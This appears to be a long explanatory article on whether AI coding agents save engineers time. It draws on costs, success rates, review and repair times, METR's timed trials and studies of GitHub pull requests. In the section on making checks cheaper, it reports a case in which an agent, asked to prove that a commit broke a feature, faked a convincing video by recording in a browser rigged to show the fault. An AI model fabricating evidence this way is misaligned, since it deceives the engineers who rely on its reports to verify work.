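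The engineer had the most influence on the result and, as one of the paper's authors, also helped to report it. The squad of one still relied on other people, including an accessibility specialist who approved each feature. However, Vilas Boas and colleagues point out that later models handle work across several codebases better than those of 2025 did, so the same arrangement might do better now.

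Even they don't recommend a team of one as a general model, because nobody could take over if the engineer fell ill or left. They suggest two engineers who share a part-time product strategist, but they haven't tried it. The two engineers could also review each other's instructions to the agents, but they would have to keep each other informed.

### Salaries and token bills

Ptacek's comparison of an intern with a $20 subscription was already out of date for heavy users the summer he published it. The engineer at Itaú used an estimated 5,000 to 7,000 reais' worth of AI tools in nine weeks. At roughly 5.4 reais to the dollar, that is $450 to $630 a month, more than 20 times the subscription price.

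Spending has risen quickly since then, as companies increasingly pay by the token, the small unit of text in which providers measure use. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) reports that the median organisation among its customers spent about $1,500 on AI in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly $44,000 in the second quarter of 2026. DX sells software for tracking such figures, so its customers may watch their spending more closely than most. An organisation would need more than 700 developers for a quarterly bill of $44,000 to come to $20 a month each. With 100 developers, it would be nearly $150 a month each. These averages cover everyone in an organisation, including people who seldom use an agent.

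The $20 is therefore the price of a basic subscription, and running agents all day costs far more. At the $10 to $12 an hour that Yegge quoted in 2025, one agent working eight to ten hours a day costs about $20,000 to $30,000 over 250 working days.

That is still much less than a junior's pay. The lowest-paid tenth of the retailer's engineers earned up to about $110,000 a year in salary and stock when staff were returning to the office in 2022 and later. Benefits, payroll taxes and equipment cost extra.

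| Cost | Dollars per year |
|---|---|
| Basic subscription, 2025 | 240 |
| AI tools for one engineer at Itaú's 2025 rate | 5,400–7,500 |
| One agent running all day at Yegge's 2025 rate | 20,000–30,000 |
| Junior's salary and stock | About 110,000 |
| Experienced engineer's help for a junior in her first year (300 hours, as assumed earlier) | 36,000 |

The table omits the experienced engineer's time with the agents, which is often the largest cost of using them. Itaú spent 60,000 reais on the engineer, nine to 12 times what it spent on the tools. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, $7,500 a year buys about 15 minutes of her time per working day. A $15,000 tool is therefore worth the extra money over a $7,500 one if it saves her at least 15 more minutes a day.

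The cost becomes significant when one person runs many agents. Five agents working all day at Yegge's rate would cost $100,000 to $150,000 a year, about as much as a junior engineer. The person running them could keep up with all five only if each worked for long stretches without her help.

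## What it costs to check and repair the code

The number of agents one engineer can run depends on how often their code is right (P), how long she takes to check it (C), and how long she takes to fix it when it's wrong (F). The date filter example used invented values for all three. Since 2025, researchers have measured success rates many times but rarely estimated repair times, and good figures for checking times are the hardest to find.

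### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) is the most direct test of the claim that code need only be easy to fix. METR took 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 78 minutes on average. It gave the tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and ran the agent's code against tests it hadn't seen, which the developers had written for their own versions. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial further work.

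The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. None of the 15 changes that METR read was ready to merge.

| Fault | Among the 11 changes that failed the tests | Among the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Breaks formatting or typing rules | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems, such as long-winded or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

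Every change had at least three of these faults. One task, for example, was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's version worked, but it lacked proper tests and documentation, broke the project's formatting rules and didn't use an existing function that would have done part of the job. METR thought a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

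METR estimated that the changes needed an average of 42 minutes of repair each, or 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. Because every change needed repair, the first-try success rate was zero, and by Glyph's formula delegating could not have saved time. But a developer who repaired the drafts could still have saved time if writing the instruction, waiting and checking took less than 36 minutes (78 minus 42), or less than 52 minutes (78 minus 26) for the four changes that passed the tests.

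METR calls its repair-time estimates very rough, and they are probably too low in one respect. Its staff compared each draft with the finished human version, so they knew what a good solution looked like, while someone repairing a draft usually doesn't. On the other hand, the estimates assume that a person makes the repairs, although an agent could add missing documentation after a one-sentence reminder. METR also used a basic agent, and both projects have unusually strict standards, so a team with looser standards would have had less to fix.

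### What maintainers would accept

In March, METR (2026) published a larger study in which four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three Python projects. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and the main comparison used only those that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written what.

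The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR scored each model relative to that figure. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests when the job would take a person about 50 minutes. It had an even chance of satisfying a maintainer only when the job would take about eight minutes.

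A rejection doesn't show how much work is left. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many rejections of human changes must have been over small problems. METR repeated the comparison, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there, and found a similar gap between test results and maintainers' judgments, so many of the rejected AI changes evidently needed more than minor fixes.

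AI-written code can also become quicker to fix while the success rate stays the same. Maintainers accepted hardly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the older model's changes failed the tests, while many of the newer one's worked and fell short only on code quality. Working code with poor style is usually quicker to repair than code that doesn't work, so the acceptance rate alone understates the progress between the two models.

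METR gave the agents one attempt and no feedback, and it doesn't rule out that they could have met the maintainers' standards with better instructions. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' tests. In the agents' favour, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier study.

Newer models still fail many reviews when the tasks are hard. In June 2026 Cognition, the company behind the agent Devin, published a benchmark based on the criteria that more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects use to decide whether to merge code. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the hardest subset, 13.4%, according to *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax. That score is weak evidence of how models do on ordinary tasks like the date filter, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

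### Trying the model first

The GDPval calculation, in which an expert tries the model once and redoes the task herself if the attempt isn't good enough, turns such success rates into hours. Patwardhan and colleagues write her expected time as

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's running time, R the time she needs for the review, w the share of attempts that beat the professional's work, and H the time the task takes her by hand. For GPT-5 this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes instead of 404, hence the 1.12-fold speedup. If she allows the model up to n attempts before taking over, the formula becomes

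(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿH

With three attempts she needs about 317 minutes and is 1.28 times as fast.

With a single attempt, she saves time only if M + R is less than wH. Waiting and checking must therefore take less time than the success rate multiplied by the time she would need to do the task herself.

The 109 minutes are one of the few measurements of how long checking takes, but they come from graders who were judging a task for the first time and had to study the request and its reference files before comparing rival versions. An engineer who ordered the work herself already knows what she asked for, so she should be quicker.

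The standard for success is also higher than most engineers would set, because an attempt must beat an experienced professional's work rather than just be good enough. If an expert rejected only the roughly 29% of GPT-5's losing attempts that count as bad or catastrophic, she would redo 0.61 × 0.29, or about 18%, of the tasks. Her expected time would fall to 185 minutes, making her 2.2 times as fast as without the model. Part of this gain comes from a lower standard, since she would often accept work that the graders liked less than the professional's.

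The formula assumes that the review catches every failure. Patwardhan and colleagues note that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Catastrophic mistakes made up roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the professional's own work is unacceptable.

The formula omits the time spent writing the request, which also matters because a shorter request can lower the success rate. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A standing instruction can help and adds almost no work per task. One general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files and layouts before handing them over raised its win rate by five percentage points.

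### How agents' pull requests fare

Most evidence on acceptance comes from GitHub, where anyone can see whether a project merged an agent's pull request. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) sorted 7,156 agent pull requests by type of task. All dated from December 2024 to July 2025, and someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on each one.

| Type of task | Share merged |
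|---|---|
| Housekeeping, such as updating version numbers | 84% |
| Documentation | 82% |
| Restructuring existing code | 71% |
| New features | 66% |
| Bug fixes | 66% |
| Tests | 62% |
| Performance improvements | 55% |

Agents may do better at documentation because it is easier, or maintainers may review it less strictly. Merge rates differed most between agents for bug fixes, where projects merged 83% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 46% of Devin's. But the agents worked in different projects for different people, so the difference may not reflect ability alone.

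*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests written with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers had written for the same projects without it. The projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Of those merged, 54.9% and 58.5% respectively were merged without revision. This means that about 46% of all the Claude Code pull requests were merged without revision, compared with 53% of the others.

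When the pull requests needed revision, Watanabe and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the number of commits, lines or files involved. Nearly half of the revisions to Claude's code fixed bugs, and others updated documentation, restructured code or tidied its style. The model's code apparently needed about as much repair after submission as the developers' own, which supports Yegge's argument. But a developer may well have read and repaired Claude's draft before submitting it, and the pull request doesn't show that work. The 46% therefore describes a developer and an agent together, and the agent's own rate was probably lower.

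Projects also reject pull requests for reasons other than the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, closely read 717 of 9,799 pull requests by agents. Only 35.7% of the rejections they read followed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% had causes such as duplicate work or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no stated reason. Projects rejected 37% of the 9,799. If the sample is representative, about 13% of all the pull requests were rejected after a clear failure by the agent, or at most 25% if the agent also caused every unexplained rejection.

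Among the merged pull requests, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. These were half of all the pull requests in the study, close to the 46% that Watanabe and colleagues reported. In 7.7% of merges, the agent revised its code after feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer added commits, often to supply missing tests or follow the project's conventions. Peralta and colleagues say they couldn't measure how much effort this took.

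The size of a change also matters. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which projects merged larger changes by agents less often. In the sample examined by *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), every pull request rejected for being too big came from an agent. An engineer can avoid this problem by asking for the invoice export in several small pieces, but she then has to write more instructions.

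### How closely people look

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. The only person who reviewed the code was the pull request's own author in 40.1% of agents' pull requests and 21.5% of people's. Self-review of an agent's pull request is less of a concern if the author is the engineer who instructed the agent, because she is then checking code she didn't write.

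AI tools now do much of the reviewing too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. Among those with a recorded review, 58% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's had comments only from AI reviewers. People reviewed 8% of the agents' pull requests and 25% of the people's without any AI help. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, so these reviewers were checking and fixing the code in the same step. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, so the lack of a human comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

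When people do discuss AI-written code, they seem to go back and forth slightly more. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If every round took equally long, a five-minute check would take about five and a half minutes. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests slightly faster than people's on average. Both results can be true because the time to merge includes waiting for the author's replies, and an agent replies within minutes. Neither result measures how long reviewers spend reading, so they give only weak evidence on C.

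### Success without correction

The GitHub studies mostly cover agents from the first half of 2025. Anthropic has data on later agents from its own staff, who use Claude Code for their work. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the agent succeeded without needing correction 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Based on Anthropic's chart, *RSI Is the New AGI* puts success on routine tasks, which had less room to improve, at 65% in September 2025 and 90% in May 2026.

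A Claude model counted a session as a success if it judged that the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without corrections. A fault that the engineer didn't notice might not show up in the session record. The 76% therefore measures how often engineers didn't have to step in, and it may overstate how often the code was right. The kinds of tasks also changed over the period. Anthropic's engineers presumably know better than most how to instruct its model.

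Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Among the sessions in which people in software jobs produced code, 89% were at least partly successful and 34% were verified successes, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. The true rate of usable code probably lies between the two, since an engineer who is happy with a result may close the window without saying so.

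The success rate also depends on the person. Users who appeared to be novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, while those rated intermediate or higher reached it 28% to 33% of the time, even when the researchers compared similar kinds of work. If an engineer uses someone else's P in her own calculation, her estimate may therefore be badly wrong.

Progress has been even faster on whole delegated projects. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents' work on real, paid freelance projects is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index covers much besides software, so its scores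 can't be used as values of P for code.

It does show how much more time a client can now spend on checking and still save time overall. Suppose she could do a project herself in ten hours and would start from scratch if the agent's attempt failed. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the agent first saves her time on average only if instructing it and checking the result take less than 15 minutes. At 41.3%, the limit is just over four hours.

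### Making checks cheaper

An engineer can lower C by automating part of the checking. Willison (2025) suspects that he finds language models more useful than many other programmers do because nearly all of his code has automated tests. If a model solves his problem with strange, convoluted code, he can use the tests to show that it works. He then has the model rewrite the code until he likes it, running the tests after each change. He still reads the code, but he doesn't have to rely on reading alone to tell whether it works.

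Models can write tests too, but Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, advises against relying on the ones they produce by default. Everyone Luu has talked to who cares about testing finds them poor. A compiler engineer describes them as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Luu recommends random-input testing instead, also known as fuzzing. For the invoice export, it would work like this:

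1. A program invents thousands of companies, clerks and invoices, including odd ones, such as a customer with a comma in its name or an invoice for zero euros.
2. It runs the export for each of them.
3. It checks rules that must always hold. For example, the spreadsheet must never contain an invoice that the clerk couldn't open in the application.
4. If a rule fails, it saves the input, so that the engineer or an agent can reproduce the fault and test for it again after every later change.

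Luu learned this method at Centaur, a company that designed processors. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and engineers didn't review code by default. Luu says the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. This is one person's account of a hardware company that put about 55% of its effort into testing, so it doesn't show that a typical software team can stop reviewing code. But Luu reports that the method has since worked on every kind of software he has tried it on, and that it usually finds more bugs than asking a model to look for them, with fewer false alarms.

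As of June 2026, Luu found that a random tester written by a model would turn up real bugs in most projects within minutes, but would miss basic cases that a person would have covered even in a hurry. Someone who knows the software still has to tell the model how to vary the inputs.

Such a tester takes time to set up but shortens each later check. If the engineer spends an hour setting one up for the invoice pages and it cuts each check from 20 minutes to five, she recovers the hour after four changes. For a script she will run only once, she would do better to look at the output.

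She can also have a second agent review the first one's work, as Anthropic does for every proposed change to its codebase. When Anthropic ran its reviewer over old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. That is impressive, since some very good engineers had missed those bugs, but it reduces the need for human checking only a little. In Lijo's example, where half the drafts are faulty, having an agent remove a third of the faulty drafts first would reduce the time the engineer should spend checking from 20 minutes to about 18.

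A reviewing agent can also waste time by reporting bugs that don't exist. Luu found that having independent agents repeatedly test each reported bug cuts these false alarms substantially, especially if the agents are told to take different points of view. Demanding evidence, such as a video of the bug, also helps, but someone has to check the evidence. In mid-2025, Luu asked an agent to prove that a particular commit had broken a feature. The agent produced a convincing video of the feature working before the commit and failing afterwards. Luu then tried both versions by hand and found that the agent had faked the video by recording it in an artificial browser set up to show the fault.

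### What tests cannot show

Tests miss a forgotten permission check unless one of them covers permissions, and an agent that forgets the check in its code will probably forget to test for it too. Tests also don't detect needless complexity, and they can fail correct code. OpenAI points out that developers often write a test to confirm one particular solution, so another correct solution may not pass. This seems to have been rare in METR's larger study, where maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one of those tasks.

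Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a case in which tests helped but weren't conclusive. Vendetect, the security company's program for finding copied code, crashed for one user, who asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated function that calls itself, rewrote it and submitted a pull request with a detailed explanation. The reviewer, who had written the function months earlier, found the explanation plausible, and the program no longer crashed with the new code.

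But Vendetect now produced no output, and its tests failed. The reviewer went back to the old code, reproduced the crash and spent some minutes debugging. The crash came from two of the user's files, not from the function. Their names differed only in a capital letter, and a Mac's file system normally can't keep such files apart. The tests had quickly shown that Claude's version was broken, but they couldn't show that it addressed the wrong problem. The reviewer had to find the real cause without any help from the draft, and so did the whole job as well as checking the draft.

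Sometimes nobody has recorded what the right behaviour is. Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a tiny function from the programming language C into Python. The function adds one to a number. All three gave the same, obvious answer, which works for any ordinary number. But C can't store integers above a certain size, and if the function goes past that limit, the program might wrap round to a different number, crash or do something else. Python returns the next number. Whether the difference matters depends on what the original programmer expected to happen at the limit, and an engineer can't write a test for that until she finds out.

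## Whether programmers finish tasks sooner

Success rates, checking times and repair times come from different tools and tasks, so combining them gives only a rough idea of whether delegating saves time. Timing whole tasks with and without AI tests this more directly, because the time with AI includes instructing, waiting, checking and fixing, along with any code the programmer still writes herself.

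### Early trials of autocomplete

The first trials found large gains. In 2023, Peng and colleagues reported that developers with GitHub Copilot finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster than developers without it. Less experienced developers gained more, as Vilas Boas and colleagues recount. But everyone in the trial wrote the same very simple web server, with tests they could see, and the model's training data probably included plenty of similar code.

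*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three trials of autocomplete among developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Juniors gained most, while senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing measurable. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests instead of hours, so some of the gain may reflect smaller pull requests.

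### Sixteen developers in code they knew well

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial that timed 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards.

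Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then simulated a coin toss for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. They had defined each task before the coin toss, so they couldn't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into more pull requests. METR paid them $150 an hour, regardless of what they finished.

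On tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They used Cursor's agent on 55% of these tasks and its chat on 48%, so the trial tested a mix of early agents, chat and autocomplete.

| Effect of AI on task time | Change |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
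| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The measured increase in task time with AI has a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. At the central estimate, a task that would take an hour by hand took 71 minutes with AI but felt like 48.

The raw averages differed by even more, 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting

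log T = α + β·AI + δ·log T̂ + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and T̂ is the forecast for doing it without AI. The letter ε stands for everything else that made a task fast or slow. The change in time is e^β − 1, which came to 0.19. The result also held up when the researchers used the length of the screen recordings instead of the reported times.

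This supports the sceptics' claim that people who use the tools every day can misjudge how much time they save. The developers were wrong about the average but had some idea of which tasks suited the tool, as AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save a third of the time or more. Some may also have mistaken less effort for less time. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial.

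### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled what the developers were doing in 84 hours of usable recordings, about ten seconds at a time. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more of the time. Reviewing and cleaning up the model's output took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is about 11 minutes of review and clean-up and five of waiting.

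The 9% leaves out testing and debugging, which the researchers counted separately, though both are partly ways of checking code. This may be partly why the figure is smaller than one might expect if checking and repair use up the time saved. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions in Cursor, so they also spent time on output they didn't keep. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and wrote the code by hand. All of them said they had to modify the code they kept, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

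METR's test of an unsupervised agent in the same period seems to suggest, by contrast, that delegating saves time, since METR estimated that repairing the agent's drafts took less time than doing the tasks by hand. Neither study shows why the results differ. METR's rough estimates of repair time may have been too low, or the 16 developers, who mostly worked alongside the model, might have finished sooner by handing over whole tasks and repairing the results.

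### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. One is over-optimism, because the developers were free to ignore the AI and presumably would have if they had noticed it was slowing them down.

Familiarity with the code is another factor. AI slowed the developers more on familiar kinds of task and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One developer who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points when someone saves or shares code, thought AI had saved three hours. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a codebase, said an agent couldn't possibly do better there.

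Large, old codebases also made the model less useful. It sometimes changed unrelated code, and the developers had to find and undo those changes. The developers also knew things that nobody had written down. One knew that a particular line had to stay so the program would still work with old data, and found it very hard to give the model that kind of background. The fifth likely cause is the low acceptance rate.

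These explanations are tentative, since 16 developers are too few to test 21 causes separately. Still, they suggest that the result applies best to the engineer who knows her invoice system thoroughly, and much less to someone starting a new project or working in unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI saving a lot of time in those settings.

The developers might have needed more practice, but too few of them had enough experience with Cursor to tell. Only 44% had used it before, and the one developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him brings the gain for experienced users to roughly zero.

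Becker and colleagues found evidence against several other explanations for the slowdown. The developers mostly used the best models of the time, and those who used similar editors with and without AI were still slower with AI. The developers used AI in only three of the 54 recorded tasks where METR had forbidden it.

### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. Some of the new developers worked on smaller and newer projects.

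| Developers | Trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

For the developers who returned, a task that would take an hour without AI now took about 49 minutes with it. But both of the later confidence intervals include zero change, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time.

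METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, mainly because of who took part and what they worked on. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the trial is missing those who expect the most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

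Suppose a developer withholds a fifth of her work from a trial, measured by how long it would take by hand. If AI saves her 4% of the time on the tasks she submits and 50% on the tasks she withholds, it saves her 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%, across all her work. That is more than three times the saving the trial would show.

The missing tasks matter only if developers can tell where AI will help. The first trial showed that they overestimate its benefits, but it also suggested that they know which tasks suit it better than others. The withheld tasks therefore probably offered larger savings than the submitted ones, even if not tenfold. Another problem was that, after the coin toss, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

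Agents also made it harder to record how long a task took. If the engineer starts an agent on the date filter at ten, works on something else until eleven and then spends 10 minutes checking the result, the filter could be recorded as taking 10 minutes or 70. Some developers told METR that they had trouble reporting their time because they often did unrelated work while an agent was running.

METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

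### Tasks that AI makes cheap

Some developers in the second trial said they had also switched to tasks that suited agents. This is task substitution, the shift towards tasks that AI makes easier, some of which nobody would have done without it. Because of this shift, the question "how much faster are you with AI?" has more than one correct answer.

*Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes her an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now produces eight pull requests a day instead of four, and still writes four documents.

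With AI, her old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, so she is 33% faster (8/6) on that work. She is 50% faster (12/8) on her new day's work, which takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI. The gain in value is between these two figures, because the four extra pull requests are worth something, but probably less than the first four. If the value of her work is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

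The three answers differ more as AI gets better. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI.

| Gain in productivity | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on the old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Measured by value | 41% | 124% |
| Measured on the new tasks | 50% | 200% |

This order holds if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. If they overestimate its help, as the 16 developers did, they may spend too much time on the tasks they give to AI, and the order may not hold.

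METR calls something a "Cadillac task" when it adds little value and a person does it only because AI has made it quick. Suppose the engineer has an agent build a colourful chart of the company's invoices. It takes her half an hour and would have taken ten hours by hand, so she has worked 20 times as fast. But if she would have spent at most 40 minutes to get the chart, she has gained ten minutes, not nine and a half hours.

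Work that people would otherwise have put off can still be valuable. A bug that has annoyed customers for two years may be well worth fixing once the fix takes ten minutes. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, found that employees often used coding agents for tasks they would otherwise have deferred, for exploration, and in code or technologies they didn't know. The first METR trial suggests that AI helps most when the code or technology is unfamiliar.

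### Estimating the time without AI

If developers won't work without AI, researchers can estimate how long their finished work would have taken by hand. METR did this with 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It used a model to estimate from each record how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time the staff actually spent.

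Amy Deng, who ran the study, treats these factors as a soft upper limit on the true gain. In a sample of eight pull requests by one person, three and a half wouldn't have existed without AI, and those made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. People also don't use Claude Code all day. If someone spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings, the factor for the whole day is (4 × 4 + 4)/8 = 2.5.

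The time estimates are rough as well. When Deng compared 34 of them with people's own estimates, they were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too high. The method may also undercount the time people spent, because it counts only the ten-minute periods in which they typed a message. It would miss half an hour spent just reading code. Reading is a large part of C, so this could make the agent look considerably better than it is.

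The person with the highest factor kept an average of 2.3 main agents running at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Deng suggests that trials in which developers do one task at a time may miss some of the gain. But this comparison covers only seven people, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to OpenAI's public Codex repository. It had three models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken one engineer without AI, then added up the middle estimates for 41 core contributors, day by day.

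| Period | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to mid-June 2026 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day by hand, so the days in the last column suggest that AI really helped, if the estimates are right. The estimates are uncertain, since for a typical pull request the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. The 2.0% in the first row is only two of 101 days of work, but the rise from late 2025 is much clearer.

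Even in the latest period, and even for engineers building a coding agent, three-quarters of the days contained less than 12 hours' worth of merged work. Epoch AI considers its figures an upper limit, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The repository also doesn't show how long they worked on a given day.

### What people report in 2026

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately how AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The group included 87 software engineers, along with researchers, academics, students, founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. One would expect this difference if people had moved towards tasks that AI makes quicker.

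Asked the same question about each year, the median respondent said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what METR's 16 developers believed at the time. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast as without it, but by the recorded times they were 0.84 times as fast. If people in 2026 overestimated the gain by the same proportion, AI's true multiplier would be about 1.3 instead of the reported 2. This calculation only illustrates how much the bias could matter, because nobody has shown that the error stayed the same, and the two studies asked different people about different things.

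METR has doubts about the survey answers. Its staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had work it could see publicly, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may favour people with strong views on AI.

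People still report losing time for the same reasons as the 16 developers did. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 67 people described what had lost them time when using agents. Wrong or poor output came up in 49% of the answers, prompting and steering in 21%, and checking in 18%. The survey's question about hours saved didn't cover the time people spent on colleagues' AI-generated material, so the hours one person reported saving could include work passed on to someone else.

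### What eight times as much code is worth

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the idea of diminishing value to interpret Anthropic's report that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as before. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding and half on other work, and AI helps only with the coding. In the simplest model, the value of her work is

value = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

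This is the square-root rule from METR's example with documents and pull requests. If she produces eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, her output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

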